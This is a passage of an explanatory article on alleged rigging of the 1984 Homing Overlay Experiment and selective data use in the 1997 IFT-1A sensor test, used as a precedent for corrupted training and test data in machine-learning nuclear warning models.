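# Rigged and unrepresentative missile-defense tests as a precedent for corrupted data in nuclear warning models

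## How missile-defense tests and warning models depend on scarce data

The United States has worked on defenses against ballistic missiles since the 1950s, and two long disputes concern whether the people running the tests shaped the evidence. One is over an allegation that officials rigged the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1984, in which an Army interceptor hit an unarmed mock warhead. The other grew out of a sensor test in June 1997, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), and concerns whether interceptors could tell a warhead from the decoys an attacker releases with it to distract the defense. Official reviews confirmed undisclosed enhancements, selected data and simplified tests, but they did not find that the 1984 intercept was faked or that there was research misconduct in the review of the 1997 test.

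The disputes may also bear on warning models, machine-learning models that help detect, classify or assess a possible missile attack from sensor data. Such a model learns from training data, and its developers measure its performance on a separate set of examples, the test data. Since nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, some of the examples in these sets have to be synthetic, meaning generated by a simulation rather than recorded by a sensor. An enemy, or the program that supplies the examples, might try to corrupt them.

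### Warning and interception

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies under power only during the initial boost phase, when its engines burn and produce a bright exhaust plume. This phase lasts three to five minutes for current missiles, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and it lasts a minute at most. The whole flight from North Korea to Boston takes about 40 minutes.

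Infrared sensors on satellites detect a missile's exhaust plume and, together with radars close to the launch site, give notice of a launch within about a minute. Five large early-warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, then track what is flying. The US Space Force operates the satellites and these five radars, and both also supply data to the missile defense system. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a fiscal year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists them as part of that system. DOT&E oversees weapons tests independently of the weapons programs.

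Warning and interception are still different tasks. A warning system has to establish whether a launch has happened, how many missiles are in the air and where they are heading, so that people can decide how to respond. A false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed attack. The narrower task of interception is to identify the warhead among the objects in view and predict where it will be when the interceptor arrives. A radar that tracks a whole cluster of objects toward North America provides most of the information needed for warning, even if its echoes don't show which object is the warhead.

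Missile defense and missile warning both depend on data about signatures, the patterns of infrared or radar signals that objects give off or reflect over time. Both also need some prior idea of what a hostile missile looks like, which missile defense gets from threat models. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), a review by the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes a threat model as a computer representation of how a missile would perform in the real world. Intelligence agencies assess a foreign missile's size, performance and signature, and the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops the defenses, builds the model from their assessment. The agency uses the model to design interceptors and prepare tests, and bases the algorithms that look for the warhead on it. According to DOT&E, testers also used modeling and simulation in April and May 2025 to evaluate the early-warning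 radar at Clear, Alaska, after an upgrade to its object classification.

### Why decoys work in space

Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects alike, and above the atmosphere there is no air to slow the light ones. A balloon released beside a warhead therefore stays on the warhead's path for the whole midcourse phase, as do the spent final stage, loose insulation and other debris. The defense has to pick out the warhead from the decoys and debris around it, a task called discrimination. *MDA Discrimination* (2010), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, notes that the defense faces this problem even when the attacker uses no decoys. The atmosphere eventually strips away the light objects, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes.

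A kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that steers itself into a warhead in space and destroys it by collision, cannot wait that long. It also works from very little information. *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8* (Wright and Gronlund, 2002) assumes a sensor with a one-degree field of view and 256 by 256 detector elements. At a range of 15 kilometers, each element covers a patch about one meter across, so a warhead a meter or two long falls on one or two elements and looks like a point of light. The kill vehicle and its target approach each other at 7 to 12 kilometers per second, which leaves one or two seconds before impact. Accelerating sideways at ten times gravity, the kill vehicle could shift its path by only 50 to 200 meters in that time (half the acceleration multiplied by the time squared). In one intercept test the objects were roughly a kilometer apart, too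 far for the kill vehicle to change targets once its sensor could make out shapes.

The choice has to rest on how bright each point is in a few wavelength bands and how that brightness changes. Brightness depends on temperature, shape, surface coating, sunlight and viewing angle. A tumbling cone flickers, unlike a plain, evenly coated sphere. Weight can also have an indirect effect, because a heavy warhead cools more slowly than a balloon when both pass into the Earth's shadow. The Army Science Board (1989), an advisory panel to the US Army, listed that difference among the prime candidates for telling warheads from decoys, but the same report described an insulating shroud that might remove it.

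An attacker can disguise the real warhead as a decoy instead of building a good imitation warhead. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) analyzes a version of this in which the attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases it among many empty ones.

### Reference data and training data

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review of flight test IFT-1A, gives an unusually clear public account of discrimination software. Boeing supplied the sensor, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software. The software extracted a few features from each object's signal and compared them with reference data, which were the features predicted for each expected object at that point in the flight. It then ranked the objects by their likelihood of being the mock warhead.

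The ranking can fail when an object doesn't match the reference data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference data give the warhead a brightness of 10, plus or minus 1, and a balloon a brightness of 30, plus or minus 3. A point of light at 10.5 goes to the top of the ranking and a point at 29 to the bottom. But if the balloon inflates only halfway and shines at 10, it ranks first, even though the sensor has measured correctly and the arithmetic is right.

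TRW obtained its reference data for IFT-1A from 1,000 simulations. The Phase One Engineering Team, scientists from federally funded research centers, reviewed the software in 1998. They judged it well designed but fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the predictions did not closely match what the sensor measured. Good predictions require advance knowledge of the objects, the viewing geometry and the timing. Testers have that knowledge because they choose the hour and the trajectory. Wright and Gronlund pointed out that reference data might be valid only for a test at that hour on that trajectory.

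Reference data and machine-learning training data both determine in advance what the software treats as a warhead or a launch, and both fail when the real object differs from the examples. Engineers choose the features in reference data and predict their values from physics, so a reviewer can look up the brightness of the large balloon and ask where the number came from. A machine-learning model derives its own features from many examples and spreads them over many internal numerical weights, so there is no single entry for balloons to check. A mistake in reference data should therefore be easier to find. It is also easier to make on purpose, since changing a few predicted values can reorder the ranking, whereas changing a learned model usually means changing the examples and training again.

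In machine learning, test data must not influence training, and the same rule applies to missile-defense tests and warning models. For reference data, this means engineers must finalize their predictions before the flight that tests them.

### What stands in for a real attack

No country has ever fired nuclear-armed ballistic missiles at another. Developers make do with substitutes.

Flight tests are the best controlled source of missile-defense data and the rarest. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to protect the continental United States against ICBMs, has had 20 intercept tests since 1999, at $200 million to $300 million each. Safety rules prevent a full rehearsal along the path an enemy missile would take. GAO found in 2020 that, over the previous decade, the Missile Defense Agency had conducted only 37 percent of its planned yearly testing as originally planned.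 Few flights come close to being representative, meaning that their targets, conditions and surprises resemble those the system would meet in use. DOT&E reports that the agency often designs tests to demonstrate a particular new capability instead.

Foreign launches are more plentiful. GAO reports about 70 ballistic missile flight tests in 2005 and nearly 180 in 2016. These launches probably help warning more than interception, because every launch produces a plume, while a test reveals decoys only if the missile's owner releases them within view. According to the Army Science Board, the United States in 1989 had good radar data on Soviet warheads but no optical data, and it had never observed a set of Soviet decoys that would work against the planned defense. Developers would have to invent Soviet decoys to test against. The board added that existing models could not predict the optical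 signals of even American targets. Sensors have improved a great deal since, but in fiscal 2025 DOT&E still found that adversaries were developing new threats faster than the United States could build targets and threat models to match.

Conventional wars provide some data on real missile attacks. The Missile Defense Agency has analyzed how its systems performed in recent fighting, including the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, and DOT&E calls the results highly valuable. But those missiles flew much shorter distances than an ICBM would, and no nuclear weapons exploded. The absence of nuclear explosions matters particularly for warning radars, because a high-altitude explosion would ionize the air and interfere with tracking. Research for the Department of Defense in 1963, which the American Physical Society cites, examined patches of ionized air much smaller and thinner than such an explosion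 would create. Even these caused average tracking errors of 4 kilometers in radars operating in the same frequency band as the early-warning radars. A warning model would need to handle these conditions, and any examples of them would have to be largely synthetic.

Simulation fills the gaps left by the other sources, but its quality is uneven. GAO reported in 2018 that some of the Missile Defense Agency's models produced data of limited credibility, and that using models without formal accreditation raised the risk of distorted test results. A year later, GAO found that the defense intelligence agencies could not validate the Missile Defense Agency's threat models, partly because they had little insight into how it used their assessments. As a result, flaws or bias in the models could go undetected. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations, and DOT&E has since reported that accreditation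 has sped up but significant gaps remain.

These substitutes also depend on one another. Engineers check simulations against measurements from flight tests. If someone has made a target easier or trimmed a recording without noting it, the error can pass into the simulation and then into every synthetic example it produces.

### Five ways in which evidence can mislead

Critics of missile defense often use the word "rigged" for quite different acts. It helps to separate five of them, each with an invented example:

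- A faked outcome is a reported result that did not happen. An engineer logs a detection for a launch that the satellite missed.
- A target made easier is one that someone has altered so that the system finds or hits it more readily than it would a real one. A team adds a reflector to a test missile to strengthen its radar echo.
- Selected data are the part of a recording that suits the claim. A contractor records twelve launches, scores its software on the eight with the cleanest signals and presents the score as the overall result.
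- Reference data adjusted after the result are predictions that engineers change once they have seen the answer. The software picks a balloon, the engineers revise the warhead's expected brightness, and they report only the second run.
- Test conditions that omit hard cases leave the difficult part of the task out of the trial. A laboratory tests a warning model on single launches and never on a salvo.

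Only the faked outcome is false regardless of disclosure. The other practices can be sound engineering. A first flight may reasonably use an easy target, an analyst may have good reason to exclude data from the seconds when a sensor was failing, and engineers should correct a wrong prediction before the next flight. These practices mislead when the people who rely on the result aren't told about them, or when someone claims the result shows more than it does.

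Honest error can do the same damage to a data set as deliberate distortion. The models that could not predict the signals of American targets in 1989 were wrong because nobody yet understood the measurements. The data alone will rarely show whether an error was honest, so telling the two apart usually takes evidence about what people knew and what they reported.

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters training data to change what a model learns. This happens before the attack itself, whereas a decoy confuses a sensor during it. The Army Science Board noted that in flight tests the Soviets attached tethered objects to the rear of most of their warheads, probably to hide the warheads' characteristics from American observers. This is a borderline case, because a model trained on authentic measurements of those flights could still learn the wrong thing.

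When test data are corrupted from inside a program, the usual suspected cause is program pressure, the incentives of funding, schedule, competition and reputation to make a system look better than the evidence warrants. Missile defense has faced much of this pressure. In 1998 a review panel under General Larry Welch described the national program as a "rush to failure", and the George W. Bush administration later set a 2004 deadline for fielding the system and exempted it from the usual rule of testing before buying. JASON observed that flight tests had run to a schedule and that a failed test was hard to reschedule. When IFT-1A flew, Boeing was competing with Hughes, now Raytheon, to supply the kill vehicle. The American Physical Society adds that tests are the most visible sign of what the system can do, which discourages the agency from making them harder. Such pressure is a motive to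 distort results but does not by itself show that anyone did. The midcourse program was under this pressure for two decades and still recorded nine failures in its 20 intercept tests.

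## The Homing Overlay Experiment: what was rigged and what was not

The Homing Overlay Experiment was the first American effort to stop a long-range missile by colliding with its warhead. After three failures, the US Army's last test flight succeeded in June 1984. Nine years later, former officials told the New York Times that the successful test had been faked.

Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they couldn't steer close enough to destroy their targets otherwise. By the 1970s, infrared sensors and computers had improved enough for the Army to consider destroying targets by collision instead, and it began planning the experiment in 1976. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* by Spencer, Walter and colleagues, GAO's later report on the affair, the Army wanted to know whether an interceptor with its own infrared sensor could find and track a target, then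 guide itself into it. The target was supposed to be "representative of Soviet reentry vehicles", the bodies that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere.

### Four flights

*The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), published in The Eagle by the history office of the Army's missile defense command, describes the procedure. A missile carrying a mock warhead took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California toward Kwajalein Atoll, 4,500 miles away in the Pacific. To make the test more realistic, the Army held the interceptor on the ground until a radar at Kwajalein found the target and began tracking it, about 20 minutes into the target's flight. Once the interceptor was above the atmosphere, its computer predicted the target's position and pointed a cooled infrared sensor at it. The computer then refined the target's trajectory from the sensor data and determined which object in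 view was the real target. Just before impact, the 2,600-pound kill vehicle opened a net of metal ribs about 4 meters across, which gave it some margin for error.

*Chronology of hit-to-kill missile tests* (Lewis, 1997) lists three failures followed by a hit. On February 7, 1983, a fault in the sensor's cooling system prevented the interceptor from homing, and it missed by a large distance. On May 28 it began to home, but its guidance electronics failed and it again missed widely. In December a software error stopped the computer from converting sensor data into steering commands. On June 10, 1984, the kill vehicle hit the mock warhead at a closing speed of about 6.1 kilometers per second. *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* (Parsch, 2003) gives the collision's altitude as more than 160 kilometers. According to The Eagle, radar and optical sensors on Kwajalein and a specially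 equipped aircraft all confirmed that the target was destroyed.

The Army historians add that the three misses had already supplied 90 percent of the data the experiment needed. Even if so, a fourth miss would have been very awkward, because President Ronald Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") in March 1983, and interceptors that worked by collision were an important part of it. Lockheed Martin's *Striking a Bullet with a Bullet* (2020), the manufacturer's own account, describes the fourth flight as the team's last chance to prove the idea could work.

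### The accusation and the denials

The New York Times published its story in August 1993, quoting four unnamed officials from the Reagan administration. Reeves (1993), in *Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world*, summarized their claims for British readers. A project scientist said another failure would have lost the program hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding. "We rigged the test," the scientist said. In this account, the team put a radio beacon on the target and a receiver on the interceptor, so the interceptor could follow the signal instead of finding the target by its heat.

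The officials also described a wider program of deception, which they said Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had approved. It was meant to frighten the Soviet Union into spending heavily on countermeasures, but false information also reached closed briefings for Congress. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, a military officer gave a milder account, saying that nobody had designed the program to deceive Congress but that someone had "used [it] improperly".

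The story alleged both that the Pentagon had a scheme to mislead Moscow and that the June 1984 hit was faked, but either claim could be true without the other.

Weinberger called the claim about Congress "a pile of nonsense", but would neither confirm nor deny having approved a deception program. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* collected several more technical denials. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defense official, said that the interceptor carried no receiver and that the target's beacon was too weak and the wrong type to guide it. Daniel Graham, a retired general who ran a group promoting missile defense, pointed out that the interceptor steered by optical sensors. To make it follow a radio signal, Lockheed would have had to install a different guidance system, let many engineers in on the secret and hope that the new system worked perfectly the first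 time. Eugene Fox, the retired general who had commanded the Army's missile defense organization, said the team had worked "with complete scientific integrity".

None of these men was a neutral witness, though Graham's argument doesn't depend on trusting him. Army officials were a little less categorical. They denied rigging the test, but Aviation Week (1993) reported that they acknowledged people could misconstrue some of what they had done.

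Within days, Defense Secretary Les Aspin ordered an investigation, according to The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993). *SDI* (1993), an article in the November issue of the specialist journal Arms Control Today, treated the rigging as an established fact before the results were out.

### What GAO found

Senator David Pryor of Arkansas asked GAO to investigate, and it reported in July 1994. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed part of the story but rejected the claim that had made headlines.

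The Pentagon did have a deception plan, which was to make a near miss look like a hit so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defenses. Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), an Associated Press story about the report, gives the aims as influencing arms control negotiations and Soviet military spending. According to the story, officials put explosives on the target so that it would blow up even if the interceptor flew past it. Lewis places the explosives on the interceptor instead, but GAO mentions deception hardware on the target, which fits the Associated Press version better.

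The plan was in force for the first two flights, but GAO found that it had no effect on either outcome. According to Stars and Stripes, the interceptor missed by too much for the plan to fool anyone. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the third flight, according to both GAO and Lewis, although Stars and Stripes dates this to 1984, after that flight. Some of the hardware stayed on the target but did not interfere with the interceptor's normal performance.

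GAO examined whether the two vehicles had really collided on the fourth flight and whether the interceptor had some undisclosed means of guidance. Its analysis of the test data showed that they had collided, as the Army had reported, and indicated that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The records also showed that the interceptor's own infrared sensor, not a homing beacon, had guided it.

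The target carried a radar beacon. According to The Eagle, GAO's team, led by Brad Hathaway, said the beacon helped ground crews track the target for safety. The interceptor had no receiver for it, and a beacon of that type could not have provided the final guidance anyway. People also argued about tracking beacons in later intercept tests, where the beacons had a different role.

GAO also found that officials had increased the target's infrared visibility to make it easier for the sensor to detect. GAO considered this reasonable because of uncertainty about how well the sensor would perform. But the Pentagon had not told Congress about the enhancement or the deception plan. GAO still concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance.

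The evidence for a real hit is much stronger than an unnamed scientist's claim that the interceptor followed a beacon. A beacon would have required a receiver and a second guidance system, but GAO found neither, and the records show infrared guidance. Those records were a decade old, however, and GAO worded some of its conclusions cautiously. For example, it found the data "consistent with" a collision and "no evidence" that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about whether the technology was feasible. A missing document could in principle change these findings.

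The story may have come from someone with partial knowledge who put two facts together. The target did carry a beacon, and it also carried hardware left over from a secret deception plan that few people can have known in full. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit well with a source who said "we". The denials had a weakness too. Weinberger had argued that the United States had no reason to deceive Moscow, which already knew what the Americans were doing, but Pentagon officials had evidently thought otherwise in 1983.

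### How much brighter the target was

GAO's summary does not give the method or size of the enhancement. Lewis reports that the Army heated the target to about 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38 degrees Celsius) before launch. Some accounts add that the target flew side-on to the interceptor and that its infrared signature rose by 110 percent. Neither detail appears in GAO's summary or in Lewis's chronology, so both are best treated as unconfirmed.

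From a distance, the sensor registers only the target's overall brightness (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). Heating the target makes each patch of its surface brighter, and turning it can expose more surface to the sensor. As a rough estimate, if the target would otherwise have been at 20 degrees Celsius, warming it to 38 degrees would make it radiate about a third more at a wavelength of 10 micrometers, which is typical of long-wave infrared sensors. Turning it could have a larger effect, because a cone three times as long as its base is wide shows nearly twice as much area from the side as from the nose.

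On these assumptions, heating alone would fall well short of a 110 percent increase in brightness, but heating and a side-on orientation together could produce one. This result depends on the assumed temperature of the unheated target, so the percentage means little without a stated baseline. If the unheated target would have been at about −5°C, heating alone could have doubled its brightness.

Extra brightness lets the sensor find the target sooner. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the detection range grows with the square root of the brightness:

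range with enhancement = ordinary range × √(enhanced brightness ÷ ordinary brightness)

A target one-third brighter is detectable about 15 percent farther away, and one that is 110 percent brighter about 45 percent farther away. Lewis mentions reports that the interceptor detected its target at "hundreds of miles". If, for illustration, it first detected the brighter target at 500 kilometers, it had 82 seconds before impact at the closing speed of the 1984 test. If that target was 110 percent brighter than an ordinary one, the interceptor would have detected the ordinary target at 345 kilometers, leaving 57 seconds.

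It is unclear whether the interceptor needed that extra time. Lewis doesn't attribute any of the three earlier misses to a dim target, and the second interceptor had started homing before its electronics failed, so its sensor had presumably detected something. But the first flight failed because of a problem with the sensor's cooling, and a poorly cooled infrared sensor has more trouble detecting faint objects. Engineers with one flight left had a sensible technical reason to want a brighter target, and an obvious institutional one.

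### Three questions inside the word "rigged"

The argument about the experiment has run together a faked outcome, an easier task and a failure to tell people.

According to the evidence GAO assembled, nobody faked the outcome of the fourth test, which newspapers called rigged. The Army had been ready to fake the outcome of the first two tests, an attempt that GAO's summary describes with the word "rig", but it reported both as failures. The Pentagon abandoned the plan before the fourth test.

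The Army made the task easier because engineers would learn very little about steering if the sensor never found the target. But the Army had also set out to demonstrate that the sensor could find an object resembling a Soviet warhead. The 1984 test is good evidence that a kill vehicle could steer itself into an object at 6 kilometers per second, but weaker evidence that the same sensor would have found a real Soviet warhead in time.

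Nobody told Congress about the plan or the enhancement. GAO's conclusion that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test holds if "performance" means what the interceptor did that day. But a senator deciding whether to pay for a defense against Soviet missiles would also want to know what the interceptor could do against a target that had not been brightened. Even if the Army described the hit accurately, its account could leave that senator with too high an opinion of the technology.

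According to Stars and Stripes, GAO described the measures taken for the fourth flight as secretive but not deceptive, while Pryor remained convinced that they were part of a pattern of deception. The project's earlier plan to stage a false hit does give some grounds for suspicion. But a pattern of deception implies a shared intention, and GAO had found a technical reason for the brighter target that didn't require one. Pryor's complaint about the lack of disclosure is much easier to support.

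The Army's later account in The Eagle complained that newspapers had largely ignored GAO's findings, but it left out the deception plan and the enhancement. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, also omitted both from its 2020 account. Someone who learned about the experiment only from the organizations that ran it would assume that the target was an ordinary mock warhead.

### Program pressure explains only part of the case

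The project scientist in the New York Times story said the team cheated because its funding was at risk, which would be a clear case of program pressure. GAO's findings don't support that account of the fourth flight. They also make program pressure a poor explanation for the deception plan, which was aimed at the Soviet Union.

The dates also suggest that the plan's main purpose was not to impress Congress. It was already in force for the flight of February 7, 1983, about six weeks before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, so officials can't have devised it to protect that program's budget, though the Army had an interest in its own project. They then dropped the plan after two failures, even though the need for a success was growing.

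Still, it is hard to confine a deception to a foreign audience. An explosion that convinced Soviet observers would have convinced most Americans too, including engineers and legislators who didn't know about the charge. Officials would then have had to correct the record in secret or let a false success stand at home. They never faced that choice because the interceptor never came close enough to the target for the charge to be used.

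The brighter target fits better with the idea that pressure on the program influenced the test. After three misses and with no further flights planned, officials improved their chances and did not tell those who controlled the funding. GAO's technical explanation doesn't rule out this motive, and its summary doesn't show how much each reason mattered. The case therefore gives some support to the claim that a program under pressure will make a test easier without disclosing it, but none to the claim that it will invent a result, and this limits the case's value as a precedent.

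### What a later user of the recordings would need to know

The infrared recordings from June 1984 were genuine measurements of an object in space, but the Army had altered that object to make it easier to see. The recordings could therefore mislead anyone trying to learn what a warhead looks like.

Engineers do reuse such recordings. Lewis describes an example from the successor program, the Exo-atmospheric Reentry Vehicle Interceptor System. In its second intercept attempt, in March 1992, the kill vehicle had to distinguish a target from a balloon about 20 meters away. The team used data from the previous year's flight to program the vehicle to go for the cooler object. It flew between the two and missed by several meters, partly because the objects were farther apart than expected and partly because the sensor detected the target about 0.2 seconds late. Lewis doesn't suggest that anyone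 used the 1984 recordings this way. But a rule based on which object is cooler depends on knowing whether anyone warmed the warhead before launch.

The error could be harder to spot in a simulation. Suppose an engineer in a later program has the 1984 brightness measurements but doesn't know the target was heated, and assumes it was at 20 degrees Celsius. The target looks a third too bright for that temperature, so the engineer concludes that its surface emits infrared better than it does, and enters an emissivity (the fraction of the maximum possible radiation that a surface gives off) of 0.8 instead of the true 0.6. Every simulated warhead with that surface will then be a third too bright at ordinary temperatures. Checking the simulation against the 1984 recording won't reveal the mistake, because the two will match.

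To avoid this, the engineer would need the target's temperature at launch, an estimate of how that temperature changed during the flight, and the angle from which the sensor saw the target. The most useful figure would be the signature the Army had expected from an unenhanced target, because without it nobody can correct the test data for the enhancement. The engineer would also need to know what deception hardware was still on board, since it could change the target's shape and how it held heat.

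A staged hit would have been a worse problem for the test records. They would have shown a real explosion at the right place and time, labeled as a successful intercept, and the people who knew about the charge would have been under orders to keep it secret.

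## Selected data and adjusted reference data in the 1997 sensor test

The next disputed test, IFT-1A, did not involve an attempt to hit a target. On June 24, 1997, a rocket carried a Boeing infrared sensor past a mock warhead and a group of decoys. The dispute is about what the contractors did with the data the sensor recorded.

Program officials saw the flight as an experiment to reduce risk in later tests. They wanted to find out whether the sensor worked in space, could detect small differences in infrared output and was accurately calibrated, and to record the objects' signatures. Testing TRW's discrimination software was not an original objective. According to GAO, officials added it immediately before the flight, although the tools for processing the data did not exist yet and the contractors would have to develop them quickly afterwards.

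This late addition made the purpose of the flight unclear. Engineers running an experiment can reasonably analyze a recording in several ways and keep the one that works best, but they should settle the method beforehand when verifying a finished system against its requirements. Godfrey (2007) concluded that IFT-1A was an experiment in the report of a Pentagon investigation, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*. But Boeing and TRW reported that the software had picked out the mock warhead, and directors of the Pentagon's missile defense organization later cited the flight as a demonstration of discrimination. Godfrey found such claims "overly broad".

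### What the sensor was looking at

GAO lists nine objects: the mock warhead, three lightweight replicas of a warhead and five balloons in three sizes. The rocket stage that released them was also in view, and Wright and Gronlund count it as a tenth object. Godfrey also counts ten, but describes them as a mock warhead and nine decoys, probably because the investigation counted the rocket stage as a decoy. *Ensuring Scientific Integrity in Weapons Systems Development*, a page by the MIT Science, Technology and Global Security Working Group, refers to eight decoys, which matches GAO's list. The count mattered later because some of the data covered only nine objects and people disagreed about which one was missing.

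Some of the decoys were much harder than others to distinguish from the mock warhead. From the predicted signatures, Wright and Gronlund estimated that the large balloon would look about six times as bright as the mock warhead, the rocket stage about three times as bright, and the two small balloons a third to half as bright. But the two medium balloons would have almost the same brightness as the mock warhead. One of the medium balloons inflated only partly and ended up in the wrong place, and the smallest replica moved in a way the engineers hadn't expected.

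### From infrared light to a ranking

The sensor's silicon detectors turned incoming infrared energy into an electrical signal. Onboard electronics digitized the signal, did the first part of the processing and transmitted the result to a recorder on the ground.

After the flight, Boeing processed the signals further. On a real kill vehicle, tracking software would work out which points of light in successive images belonged to the same object. TRW's tracking software wasn't working yet, so a Boeing engineer did this by hand, and Boeing passed the tracked signals to TRW.

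TRW's software then extracted features from each signal. TRW had proposed several, but the Phase One Engineering Team (POET), which reviewed the software in 1998, found only a few usable. POET's analysis used an object's brightness and the ratio of its brightness in two infrared bands. The ratio is useful because it depends much less on size than brightness does. A large and a small balloon with the same temperature and coating should have about the same ratio.

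The reference data came from TRW's 1,000 simulations, which varied the uncertain properties of each object at random. TRW used the results to calculate the average of each object's features, how widely they spread, and how they varied together. On a graph with brightness on one axis and the ratio on the other, the prediction for each object forms an ellipse that contains most of its simulated points. The software can identify an object with some confidence if its measured point falls near the center of one ellipse and far from the others, but not if it falls where ellipses overlap. The final step converted these comparisons into the probabilities used for the ranking.

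In an invented example, the reference data give the mock warhead and a medium balloon the same brightness but different ratios, 1.2 for the warhead and 1.5 for the balloon, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An object with a measured ratio of 1.22 is 0.2 standard deviations from the warhead's predicted ratio and 2.8 from the balloon's, so the ratio can identify it as the warhead when brightness alone can't.

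### A warm and noisy sensor

A partial blockage in the flow of coolant gas kept the detectors from reaching their intended temperature. According to Godfrey, they were 1.2 to 1.5 kelvins too warm at their coldest, which they reached only for the last 25 to 30 seconds of data collection. Over that temperature range, the sensor's sensitivity in one infrared band varied by almost 10 percent.

Boeing tried to correct the calibration in flight by pointing the sensor at a star of known brightness. It told GAO that the correction had worked in one band but not in the other. An error in one band distorts any feature calculated as the ratio of that band to another. In the invented example above, a 10 percent error in one band could raise the measured ratio from 1.22 to 1.34. The object would then be 1.4 standard deviations from the warhead's prediction and 1.6 from the balloon's, and the software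 could hardly tell which it was. Godfrey considered the real data accurate to about 10 percent and thought this good enough for a meaningful comparison, but that depends on how far apart the real predictions were.

Sensor experts at Utah State University, whom GAO hired, estimated that the cooling problem reduced the distance at which the sensor could detect targets by about 7 percent, and they found the sensor's design sound. But they studied how well the signals stood out from the noise and did not assess discrimination, which also depends on measuring brightness accurately. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, had separately found large errors in the sensor's brightness measurements.

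The power supply caused more false alarms than the temperature did. Its electrical noise showed up in the processed data as objects that weren't there, and the false alarm rate was more than 200 times what Boeing's requirement allowed. The rocket also turned much more slowly than a kill vehicle would, while Boeing's software for removing background noise relied on quick movements. During the slow turns, the software sometimes removed a target's whole signal along with the noise.

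Boeing knew before the flight that the cooling and power supply were faulty, although both turned out worse than expected. Because of these faults, it decided in advance not to judge the sensor by most of the requirements it had set. This was defensible in an experiment, but it left no agreed standard for calling the flight a success.

Even the distance at which the sensor first detected the targets is in dispute. Boeing reported that it was 107 percent of the required distance, but a revised report put it at about two-thirds of the "nominal" distance. Boeing said the nominal distance was what a properly working sensor would achieve, and so was much larger than the requirement, but it couldn't produce a document giving the figure. Ghoshroy (2005), a letter to Congress from the lead technical analyst on GAO's team, adds that Boeing had earlier agreed with a draft statement that the sensor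 failed to meet the requirement.

Hand tracking kept the false alarms from affecting the test of the discrimination software. An engineer reviewing the data after the flight could ignore points that didn't behave like real objects. A kill vehicle would have to do the same automatically within seconds, and GAO noted that so many false alarms could overwhelm its tracking software. Even if TRW's ranking was right, the result applied only to the final step, discrimination, after a person had done the tracking.

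### Which seconds counted

The sensor collected target signals for about 54 seconds. In its main report, TRW tested its software on 17 of those seconds. *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, which MIT professor Theodore Postol wrote and attached to a letter to the White House in May 2000, includes a timeline of the test. The sensor began observing 1,720 seconds after launch and made its closest approach to the targets at 1,780 seconds. TRW's analysis covered 1,751 to 1,768 seconds, which left out both the beginning and the end of the observation.

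The contractors had a good reason to omit the beginning of the recording. The detectors' temperature was changing quickly, and signals kept dropping out. TRW's software was designed to abandon an object if it received no new data for a certain time, so these gaps would have made it drop every object and start again. TRW also said the test version of its software couldn't process the full recording. According to Godfrey, there seems to be general agreement that the early data were too poor to be of much use.

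The data missing from the end of the recording is harder to explain. POET said TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's field of view, but GAO found from the recording that TRW had also left out several seconds of data from before then. Boeing said the images had started to streak as the sensor flew past, which wouldn't happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for its target. GAO couldn't confirm that TRW had used all the data without streaks. For the Pentagon's investigation, Air Force scientists examined the raw detector data and found about 7 more usable seconds before the streaking began and several objects left for good. Those two problems therefore explain why TRW left out the last few seconds, but not why it left out the 7 before them.

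TRW had predictions for that period. By Postol's timeline, the simulations behind the main report ran from 1,752 to 1,775 seconds, ending 7 seconds after the analysis of flight data stopped. The contractors analyzed several more seconds in an addendum dated April 1998. During those seconds, the software gave one decoy a rising probability of being the warhead, though it still ranked the mock warhead first. A retired TRW scientist told Godfrey that the rise was an anomaly caused by objects moving rapidly across the field of view.

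Some critics think up to 11 seconds of data after the cut were usable, and that the software would have picked a decoy if TRW had included them. GAO couldn't rule this out, because the addendum did not cover the whole flight. TRW officials said a later version of the software had processed a larger set of signals and still chosen the mock warhead, but GAO found no such analysis in the main report.

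It is also unclear how much data the contractors used for their first claim of success, in mid-August 1997. GAO says that both August reports used about a third of the signals. But it also cites POET's finding that the second analysis covered a shorter period than the first. Postol's timeline gives 51 seconds for the first and 17 for the second.

### How the cut can decide the answer

An invented example shows why a few seconds could matter. Suppose the software keeps a running score for each object. For 17 seconds the mock warhead gains 0.3 points a second over a decoy, and after that it loses 0.5 points a second. Its lead is 0.3 × 17 = 5.1 points at 17 seconds, and 5.1 − 0.5*t* points after another *t* seconds of analysis.

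| Where the analysis stops | Mock warhead's lead | Object ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| At 17 seconds | 5.1 | Mock warhead |
| 7 seconds later | 1.6 | Mock warhead |
| 11 seconds later | −0.4 | Decoy |

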